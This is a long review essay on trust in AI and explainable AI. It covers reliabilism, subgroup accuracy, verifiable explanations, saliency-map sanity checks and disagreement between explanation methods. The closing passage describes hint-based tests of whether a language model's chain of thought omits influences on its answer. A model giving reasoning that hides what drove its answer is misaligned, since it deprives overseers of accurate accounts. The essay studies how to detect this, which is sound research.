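The theory needs a way to tell the two apart, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, check that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary simplification in the model, look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the system. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the list for machine learning to include formal methods, measures of an algorithm's performance, and the research culture in which people build and maintain it.

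Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. Suppose a program P is meant to show how an opaque model A works, perhaps with a heat map or a decision tree. A doctor who looks at P's output comes to believe she understands A. But her belief is justified only if P describes A correctly, and P may be as opaque to her as A was. A third program to explain P would raise the same problem.

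This is a fair warning about post-hoc explanations, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma claim. If a good record can justify belief in A's results without insight into A, then a good record can justify belief in P's explanations in the same way. Researchers can test P on models whose workings they already know, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME. The argument also doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because a model that people can read needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma introduce computational reliabilism as a theory that does without transparency, but they end by accepting transparency as a further sign of reliability and even call it necessary.

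Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary for acting on an algorithm's result but not sufficient, and that doctors and patients still have to weigh the options. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm and still disagree about treatment. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between believing a result and being entitled to act on it. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

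One argument is that doctors already answer for machines they do not fully understand, such as MRI scanners. That is true, but engineers understand how a scanner forms an image and can often predict what will distort it. The developers of a large neural network may be no better able than the doctor to explain its output or predict its errors.

### Doubts about explaining single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think that current explanation methods are unlikely to win the trust of health-care staff or make a model's decisions transparent for individual patients, as others had hoped. They see thorough validation as a more direct route to these goals. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray shows which part of the image counted towards a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not whether the model responded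 to fluid in the lung or to a flaw in the picture. The doctor has to infer the reason herself, and she will tend to assume a sensible one.

In a 2021 article described in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argue that explainable AI gives users "ersatz understanding," a false impression that they understand the model better. If they are right, an explanation could make a doctor's trust less responsive to the model's quality.

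Maya Krishnan's objection is more general. Pedeferri (2021), in a piece titled *Against Interpretability*, summarises her paper of the same name as arguing that words such as "interpretability" and "transparency" have no clear meaning, and that people mostly want these things for the sake of other goals, such as fairness. Krishnan would have developers pursue those goals directly, by whatever method works. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model treats women worse than men can compare its decisions and errors for the two groups. This measures the overall effect, which she could only guess at from a thousand feature-importance lists. The objection is weaker when the goal requires reasons. An applicant who wants to dispute her refusal needs to know what the bank held against her, which she can't learn from a table of error rates.

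Explanations may still be useful to other users. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can look at hundreds of explanations and test any suspicious pattern, which a doctor with ten minutes to see one patient cannot do.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

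Some philosophers go further and say that people cannot trust an AI system at all, however well it performs. They start from Annette Baier's 1986 version of the distinction between trust and mere reliance, such as relying on a shelf. According to *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), Baier holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, not just on their habits or fear of the consequences.

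*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) examines whether any of the main theories of trust fits AI. All of them require confidence in the trusted party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to its actions. AI can meet these three conditions. They are enough for what Ryan calls the rational account, which treats trust as only a prediction. The other two theories also require the trusted party to have a certain motive, which is good will in one and a commitment for which others can hold it responsible in the other. A system that feels nothing and cannot be held responsible for its actions meets neither condition.

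Ryan rejects the rational account because it cannot explain betrayal. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it. If he stopped behaving well, they would be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, since they never trusted him. Ryan thinks an AI system can likewise disappoint people but not betray them. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them.

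*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by considering what trust is for. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, and it does so because the trusted person can respond to it. A post on the blog Justice Everywhere, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, gives the example of a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust. Such a hospital would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect.

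Not everyone accepts the restriction. *Keep Trusting* defends the notion of trustworthy AI, the basis of the European Union's ethics guidelines and, through them, its legislation. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, propose a compromise in which trustworthiness belongs to a network that includes the system and the people around it. Ryan would object that this indirectly extends trust to the machine. He notes that passengers may resent an airline for bad service without resenting each member of staff, so trust in a whole organisation need not extend to every part of it.

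Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Jacovi and colleagues define trust as a belief that the model will keep to a contract, together with acceptance of the risk, which is close to what Ryan calls reliance. Whichever word the loan officer uses, she has to decide when to accept the model's score. But the choice of word affects whom people blame. Ryan worries that calling a system trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility, and he argues against the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns. If a fault in a self-driving car's software caused a crash, he writes, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car had made its own decision. He accepts that liability may make companies slower to release products, and thinks they should be slower if that makes the products safe.

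On this view, institutions rather than users are mainly responsible for justifying trust. The firm that builds a model should say which uses it has tested and answer for harm when the model fails at them. The hospital should find out whether the model works on its own patients and teach its doctors the model's limits. The regulator should stop people using the model for untested tasks. Durán and Jongsma also want the system to rank suitable treatments rather than offer only one, so that patients can choose by their own values.

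This arrangement spares the patient a job she could not do, but she now has to judge the institutions. She never sees the tests. The hospital tells her that the model is accurate, and it may have heard this from the vendor, who profits from the sale. Even a hospital that cares about its patients and answers for every mistake may use a model that fails on some of them, because nobody checked for those failures.

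### What a test result leaves out

Suppose, for example, that the bank's developers test a new model on 1,000 past loans and find that it is right about 950 of them. Only 40 of those loans went to recent immigrants, who make up a much larger share of the people now applying.

| Borrowers in the test | Loans | Model correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 922 | 96% |
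| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

An officer who knows only the last row will expect one wrong output in 20. That is about right for most applicants, but for recent immigrants the model is wrong six times in 20. If she works in a district where they make up half of the applicants, its accuracy there is

0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.83

She will therefore encounter 17 errors in every 100 applications instead of the 5 she expected, and 15 of the 17 will concern immigrants. She has not been careless, since she relied on a real test that was honestly reported, but her trust is still too high for the applicants she sees.

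The obvious remedy is to report the middle rows of the table as well, but 40 cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. With 28 correct out of 40, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 82%, and the developers would need some 320 such loans to know it to within five points. They would also have to think of checking this group. Computational reliabilism has the same problem. Dose-AI can be reliable for adults and unreliable for children, so saying that it is reliable "most of the time" means little without specifying for which patients.

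Any evaluation depends on the test cases representing the cases in which people will use the system, and the bank's test cases do not. It also depends on conditions changing little between testing and use. Loans made before a recession, for example, are a poor guide to who will repay during one. A model can even cause such a change itself, as the pneumonia model would have done if a hospital had used it to ration care.

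The third assumption is that the metric measures what matters. If 5% of borrowers default, a program that approves everybody is 95% accurate but catches no bad loans. In medicine, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm, but accuracy counts the two errors equally. London therefore asks for trials that measure patients' health as well as the correctness of the model's labels.

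Results from one setting often fail to carry over to another. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The classifier of online posts in Ribeiro and colleagues' study did far worse on ordinary web pages than on its test data. By London's own figures, half of the drug candidates that enter phase III fail there, after passing earlier, easier tests. London can fairly take this as a reason for more demanding tests. It is also a reason to put little trust in easy tests, and one of the easiest is to score a system on held-out data from the same source as its training data.

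### Shortcuts that tests miss

Defenders of explanation answer that it can reveal such faults before anyone has the data to measure them. LIME did so for the classifier of online posts. The trial on web pages exposed the same fault, but somebody first had to think of running it. Use can differ from a test in more ways than anyone can try, and a developer who sees "Posting" at the top of LIME's list knows which one to try next. Similarly, an explanation might show the bank that its model relies heavily on the length of a borrower's credit history in the country. It would not give the figure of 70%, but it would give the bank a reason to measure the model's accuracy for immigrants.

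In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work outside the setting where it was developed, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation against its medical critics. They accept some of the criticisms but doubt that clinical validation alone can keep people in control of these systems.

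Explanations can also miss faults, because they expose a fault only if the person reading them recognises it as one. A message header is plainly irrelevant to religion, but a long credit history looks sensible for a bank to consider. If the developers had studied the explanations and found nothing odd, they might have felt safe skipping the test.

An experiment could settle a good part of the dispute. Researchers would plant faults that ordinary held-out tests do not reveal in some models, leave others sound, and give two groups of auditors the same money and time to examine them all. One group would spend everything on new test data from the places where people will use the models. The other would divide its resources between explanation tools and fewer, better-aimed tests. The researchers would then count how many faults each group found and how many sound models it wrongly judged faulty.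 If the second group did no better, explanations would add nothing to testing, and the argument from shortcuts would fail.

Doctors and loan officers still have to judge one case at a time. A fair test for them would compare users who see a model's explanation with users who see its measured accuracy for similar patients or applicants, and would measure the patients' health or the repayment of the loans. Most existing experiments compare explanations with no information, which makes explanations look better than they would against a good table of error rates. The answer may also differ between fields. A hospital can often learn within days whether a diagnosis of pneumonia was right, so testing is quick and cheap, but a bank may wait years to find out who defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

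## The view that explanations are useful when they let users check the answer

A loan officer or doctor deciding a single case needs to know whether the AI's output for that case is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves such a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the output is correct. An accurate account of the model's reasoning is of little use in this situation unless it also helps with that check.

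They restrict the claim to cases where an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Their standard of success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding, but a weaker one would be misleading, because people can improve just by deferring to a better system. Suppose the officer alone is right about 65% of applicants and the model about 80%. If explanations persuade her to follow the model more often, she may reach 75%. That is better than she does alone, but the bank would have done better still by leaving the decision to the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone beat both the person and the team.

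### Checking a path through a maze

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI recommends "yes" or "no". If she sees only the recommendation, she must either trust it without checking or solve the maze herself, and solving it herself makes the AI pointless. If the AI also draws a path, she can follow it. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that "yes" is right, however unreliable the AI is. If the path crosses a wall, she ignores it and solves the maze herself.

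A check like this can pay off even when the AI is much worse than the person. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let her tell perfectly when it is right. She accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is

0.1 + (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 55% by the same calculation. This assumes that people are equally accurate on the images the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the 10% of images the AI gets right were all ones Avery would have got right anyway, the team would score 80% and the AI would only save her time. A verifiable explanation therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is sometimes right where the person would have been wrong.

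In the maze, a valid path confirms that "yes" is right. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but "yes" could still be right because another path may exist. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw. This limit comes partly from using a path as the explanation. For a flat maze, the AI could support a "no" by marking an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit, and a person could follow that line as easily as a path.

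Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that drawing 90% of the path would still help, because the person could find the rest with little effort. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, and the AI draws a path only to the one it has chosen, the person can confirm that the path is valid but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

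They did not test either prediction, and the second seems too optimistic. The person can count the steps on the three paths, say 40, 52 and 61, but she can't easily tell whether each is the shortest to its exit, so she has to trust the AI about that. If there were a 35-step path to the second exit, the AI's answer would be wrong even though every path it drew was valid.

### Problems that are slow to solve and quick to check

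Fok and Weld compare the maze to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. Nobody has found a fast general method for solving these, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. With 50 countries there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible colourings. But if someone presents a finished map with 120 borders, checking it takes 120 glances. Computer scientists call such a solution a certificate. In the same way, the AI can do the long search through the maze and leave the person the short check. (Computers solve mazes quickly, so the comparison is about human effort.)

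Psychologists have found something similar in groups. A group can solve a maths problem or puzzle even if only one member has the right answer, provided that member can demonstrate it to the others. The others don't have to solve the problem themselves, but they need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. Users likewise need to know enough to check an AI's answer. For example, they can't check a path through a maze if they don't know that it isn't allowed to cross walls.

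Most outputs that researchers have tried to explain come with nothing that lets a user quickly verify them. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two explanations that look alike. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his place of birth. If the user trusts the encyclopedia, that sentence confirms the answer. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To find this out, the user has to read the whole review, which means doing the task herself.

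Both explanations highlight text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether it is useful. One sentence is enough to establish where Einstein was born, but a few phrases are not enough to establish what a reviewer thought. A user who checks the answer "Ulm" and accepts it still has to trust the encyclopedia, though no longer the AI. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that retrieved passages and model-written explanations both saved time for people checking an AI's answers against documents. However, the explanations led them to rely more on the answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones.

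### Credible reasons for wrong answers

As the film review shows, explanations of a model's reasoning can fail when the answer is wrong but the reason is credible. A loan officer would have the same trouble if the model rejected an applicant for a high debt ratio, but the applicant would have repaid. Debt is sensible to consider, so the officer would see no sign of a mistake in the explanation.

The opposite failure occurs when the model gives a right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the model rejects an applicant who would have defaulted, and the explanation shows that it relied mostly on the number of commas in the application. The loan officer may take this as a sign that the applicant is a good risk and approve the loan. Even if the officer avoids that error, she still has to assess the application from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time. Jacovi and colleagues would count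 this explanation as a success, because it gives the officer good grounds for distrusting the model. That is compatible with Fok and Weld's view, since grounds for distrusting a model are not evidence about whether a particular applicant will repay.

Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can be useful when it reveals an obvious flaw. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung, the doctor should be wary of the diagnosis. But they think such clear cases are too rare to help much on most tasks.

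Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is less important than verifiability for an isolated decision. An AI might guess that a maze has a solution and only afterwards look for a path to draw. The path would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but it would still prove the answer right. They compare this to people who solve a problem by intuition and then construct an argument for the solution. Conversely, a printout of all the weights of a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an output. Faithfulness remains essential for trust based on a model's reasoning. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

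They exempt several other purposes from their argument, including helping developers find faults, helping auditors and regulators examine a system, and helping people learn patterns that a model has found. They also exempt settings where the law requires a human decision even though the AI is more accurate. Explanations tend to make people follow the AI, which could raise the team's accuracy to the AI's level. This exemption is less comfortable, since a person who follows the AI because its explanations are persuasive provides little of the oversight that the law is presumably meant to ensure.

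### Twenty-nine results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they mark whether the explanation let users verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone.

| Explanation enabled verification | Complementary performance | Results | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |
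| No | Unclear whether the explanation contributed | 3 | Sentiment of reviews, logical reasoning, image classification |
| No | No | 21 | Reoffending, lending, income, treatment of sepsis |

In the three unclear results, people who saw the AI's explanations beat both the AI alone and people alone, but so did people who saw only its answers and confidence scores.

Among the other 26 results, the five marked as enabling verification are the same five that show complementary performance. Five marks placed at random would match all five successes about once in 65,780 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A more serious worry is that knowing the outcomes influenced the judgements about verification. Fok and Weld knew the results when they compiled the list, and they don't say how they chose the studies or decided which explanations enable verification.

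Most readers would probably agree with most of Fok and Weld's judgements about which explanations let people check an answer, even without seeing the outcomes. For example, a path through a maze clearly lets people do this, while a list of weighted facts about a defendant doesn't. Two studies that used questions about long texts are harder to classify. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer about a text they hadn't fully read, and the arguments didn't help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and those people did much better than they did alone and better than the assistant. Fok and Weld count only the chat as enabling verification.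 They may be right, since a person can question an assistant but not a fixed argument. But someone who didn't know the results could reasonably have doubted that talking to an unreliable assistant lets people check its answers.

The logical reasoning result is also odd, because Fok and Weld treat puzzles and maths problems as typical of tasks where one person can demonstrate the answer to another, yet they mark written reasons for answers to logic questions as not enabling verification. They also cite studies by Taesiri and colleagues and by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which explanations produced complementary performance by revealing the AI's errors. The table lists the first study as unclear and omits the second. If both results stand, an explanation can sometimes help by making a serious mistake obvious, even if it doesn't show that an answer is correct.

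The results in the table also differ in ways other than verification. Of the 21 results with neither verification nor complementary performance, 17 involved feature importance, while none of the five successes did. All five successes came from tasks with definite answers, and three of them came from general question-answering. People and AI systems often have different factual knowledge, so they might complement each other on trivia even if neither could check the other's answers.

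A better test would have raters judge each explanation before they learned the results, or would measure verifiability directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures it directly by asking people whether an answer is correct, with and without the AI's justification. In its small study of competition maths, 19 students judged correctly 84% of the time without the written solutions and 81% with them, even though a worked solution seems like something a student could check.

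The table is good evidence that feature-importance lists rarely produce complementary performance on tasks that involve predicting what people will do, but weaker evidence that this is because the lists don't let users check the answer.

### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Even if explanations are useful because they let users check answers, it isn't clear that checking makes people trust AI. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. Monitoring includes anything a user does to find out whether an output is right, such as discussing it with a colleague. By this definition, a physician who carefully checks every diagnosis the system makes relies on the system but hardly trusts it.

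Ferrario and Loi describe four physicians. The first has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers, so she monitors it very little. The second believes, also with good reason, that the system is useful only under supervision, so she watches it closely. The third monitors it as little as the first, but only because colleagues praised the system or because it is easy to use. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no opinion about the system and checks everything.

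Only the first physician has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations should produce. Evidence justifies her belief that the system is trustworthy, and this belief is the reason she monitors the system less. The belief is also warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the system's trustworthiness causes it. Ferrario and Loi say that explainability fosters trust if and only if it contributes to trust of this kind.

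Ferrario and Loi doubt that explainability justifies physicians' trust in AI. Explanations do not measure how often a system is right, and tests can measure that without them. Even if explanations help developers remove faults, a physician's trust should rest on tests of the improved system. When she reads an explanation to decide whether an output is suspicious, she is monitoring the system rather than trusting it. Some physicians may relax when they see explanations, but Ferrario and Loi argue that the explanations would not justify this. In an earlier version of their paper, which Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, they accepted that explainability justifies trust in a very limited number of cases.

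Ferrario and Loi think explanations can do more for the patient, who has to trust the physician and the AI as a pair. They imagine an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than physicians like him, so he hesitates to overrule it. An explanation shows that the AI relied mainly on parts of the image far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement. If explanations often help physicians catch errors like this, patients have more reason to trust the pair, because trusting medical AI requires trusting physicians not to rely on it completely.

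This example has the problem Fok and Weld describe, that an AI can give the right answer for a bad reason. The highlighted pixels discredit the AI's reasoning, but they don't show whether the lesion is cancer. The dermatologist and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. The dermatologist gains by overruling the AI only if it is wrong in more than half of the disagreements where it relied on pixels far from the lesion. That may well be true, but someone would have to collect such cases and count how often the AI was wrong.

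Ferrario and Loi also suggest that patients could use explainability as a proxy for how reliable a physician and an AI are together, because patients rarely see data on how well a particular physician works with an AI. Given the results that Fok and Weld collected, most current explanations are a poor proxy. If an explanation doesn't help the physician find errors, a patient reassured by it makes the same mistake as a physician who becomes less vigilant because of it.

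The explanations that are most useful for a single decision make trust in the output unnecessary. If an explanation lets a loan officer or physician fully check an output, she is no longer vulnerable to an error in it, so she does not need to trust it.

Over many decisions, checking some answers can justify trusting others unchecked. Suppose a researcher uses an AI that answers factual questions and highlights a source passage for each answer. She checks 200 answers and finds 4 wrong. She can now estimate the error rate at 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.5% to 5%, and may reasonably check fewer unimportant answers in future. Ferrario and Loi hold that explanations can justify more trust in later use only by helping developers improve the system, but this researcher has learned how reliable the system already is. The well-informed physician in their own example learned the system's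 typical errors in much the same way. The highlighted passages made it easier for the researcher to compile the system's record, and when she accepts an answer unchecked, her trust rests on that record and not on the system's reasoning.

### Outputs that nobody can check

The loan officer can't compile a record so easily, because when she makes a decision nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. Forecasts of reoffending have the same problem. Suppose 100 defendants are alike in every fact on file, and 40 of them will commit another offence within two years. The most accurate yes-or-no forecast from those facts is that none will, which is wrong about 40 of them. No explanation based on the same facts could identify those 40. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes depend partly on circumstances that neither the person nor the AI can see, which limits what any explanation can do.

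Fok and Weld group these forecasts with matters of taste and value, as tasks that may have no demonstrable answer. But unlike the correct answer to a purely aesthetic question, whether a defendant reoffends may become known later. Someone can therefore test forecasts in bulk even though the user can't verify any one of them. Of the applicants to whom the bank's model gives about a 0.58 chance of repaying, roughly 58% should repay. Fok and Weld recommend relying on either the person or the AI, depending on which has the better expected performance, and past results are the obvious evidence for that. Their view therefore leaves users who can't check outputs dependent on testing, and courts' records then have the same gap as banks', since courts never learn whether the people they detained would have reoffended.

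Explanations still have some use on such tasks. If a feature-importance list includes two late payments, the officer can check whether the applicant paid late. She may find that the credit bureau has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. She then knows that the score rests on false information, though not whether the applicant will repay, and the bank can correct the entry and run the model again.

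Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue directly against Fok and Weld that explanations can improve decisions without enabling verification. They start from an ideal reasoner who already has the facts of a case, *X*, and the model's prediction, *Ŷ*. An explanation *Z* computed from these adds nothing to the expected quality of her decisions, *R*:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

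People don't draw every conclusion the facts support, so an explanation can help by drawing their attention to something they would have missed. It can also help them use information the model doesn't have. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model weighted an applicant's unemployment heavily may know that he has since signed a contract for a new job. She still can't verify that he will repay, but she has good reason to think his score is too low.

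Guo and colleagues support this by reanalysing an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The experiment is one of the 21 results in Fok and Weld's table where the explanations didn't let people verify the answer and there was no complementary performance. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 points compared with no explanation, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. These gains are consistent with the table, because people can improve and still do worse than the AI alone. Highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points, and the difference from real highlights was within the margin of error. Random highlights carry no information about the model's reasoning, so much of the gain may have come from people reading more carefully or following the AI more often. When people judged the sentiment of two sets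 of product reviews, none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

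## Do explanations describe what the model actually did?

The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment suggest that an explanation can be useful without describing the model. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision if the user can check the answer. But it matters a great deal for intrinsic trust, such as when a loan officer trusts the bank's model because she finds its reasoning sound. If the explanation is false, she is trusting reasoning the model didn't use.

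### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may detain the defendant for reasons the model didn't use. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case; an implausible explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

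Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only how plausible it is. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing it with a human expert's reasons has a similar problem, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction will often show bad reasoning.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The highlights work as a disguised confidence score, but they don't show how the model reached its answers.

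Researchers therefore test explanations against the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs is reasoning similarly about them. If two nearly identical applicants both score 0.58, their explanations should be nearly identical too.
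- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

None of these is strictly true. Two loan officers can approve the same applicants for different reasons, and so can two models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model may give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same input, so a single run is weak evidence.

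Jacovi and Goldberg also object that most papers use the tests to look for a counterexample and then declare a method unfaithful. Every method has counterexamples, because an explanation simplifies a much larger computation and must be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Such a measurement might show that LIME describes the bank's model well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) also treats explanations as approximations and holds that no single measure of their quality is enough for every task.

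### Saliency maps and random weights

One of the best-known tests applies to saliency maps, which are feature-importance explanations for images. They brighten the pixels that counted most towards the output. Many methods compute them from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map stayed the same after they replaced the weights with random numbers, it could not be describing what the network had learned.

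A good explanation method should give a different result when the model's weights change. For a model with two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on real networks by randomising the weights layer by layer, from the output to the input, and comparing the saliency maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training examples, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

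Maps made from plain gradients and from a related method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture and involves no training. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of a bird after several layers were randomised, but the signs of their scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", no longer matched the originals. A viewer could easily miss this change, because people expect an explanation of "bird" to show the outline of a bird.

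Later researchers found faults in the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that it rewards noise. A common measure of how alike two maps *A* and *B* are includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If a method produces unrelated noise each time, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The test then registers a large change, and a worthless method passes. Binder and colleagues also point out that while the lower layers keep their trained weights, they go on ignoring the same parts of the image, such as the surface of a lake. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, Guided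 Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when researchers design the task so that they know which object determines the label. These are good reasons not to rank methods by the test, but they explain less well how a map could stay much the same after researchers randomise every layer. Such a map might still show where the objects in a picture are, but a developer couldn't use it to find out what a particular network had learned.

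### When explanation methods disagree

Users can also notice a problem without a formal test if they run two explanation methods on the same case and the results disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work, and 21 of them often found that methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

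Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *a* and *b* have in common:

agreement = |top_k(a) ∩ top_k(b)| / k

If two methods' lists of the five most important facts about an applicant share three facts, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the facts to be in the same position or to have the same sign. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 facts about each borrower, than on data with seven facts about each defendant. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On images, LIME and another method, KernelSHAP, ranked the same segments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient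 methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanations of the same score can disagree without either being false. Suppose a simple model subtracts 0.04 from an applicant's score for each late payment and adds 0.01 for each year with the same employer. An applicant has one late payment and nine years with her employer. A method that measures the effect of a small change in each factor ranks late payments first, since 0.04 is more than 0.01. A method that measures how much each factor contributed to her score ranks employment first, since her nine years added 0.09 and her late payment subtracted 0.04. Both rankings are accurate, but they measure different things, and a loan officer who sees only a list headed "most important factors" can't tell which was measured.

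Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong about what the model did.

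### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought seems to avoid these problems because the model writes it before answering. Researchers most often test it with hints. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint for a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In the bank's case, they could submit the same application with and without a note from the branch manager saying he expects a refusal.

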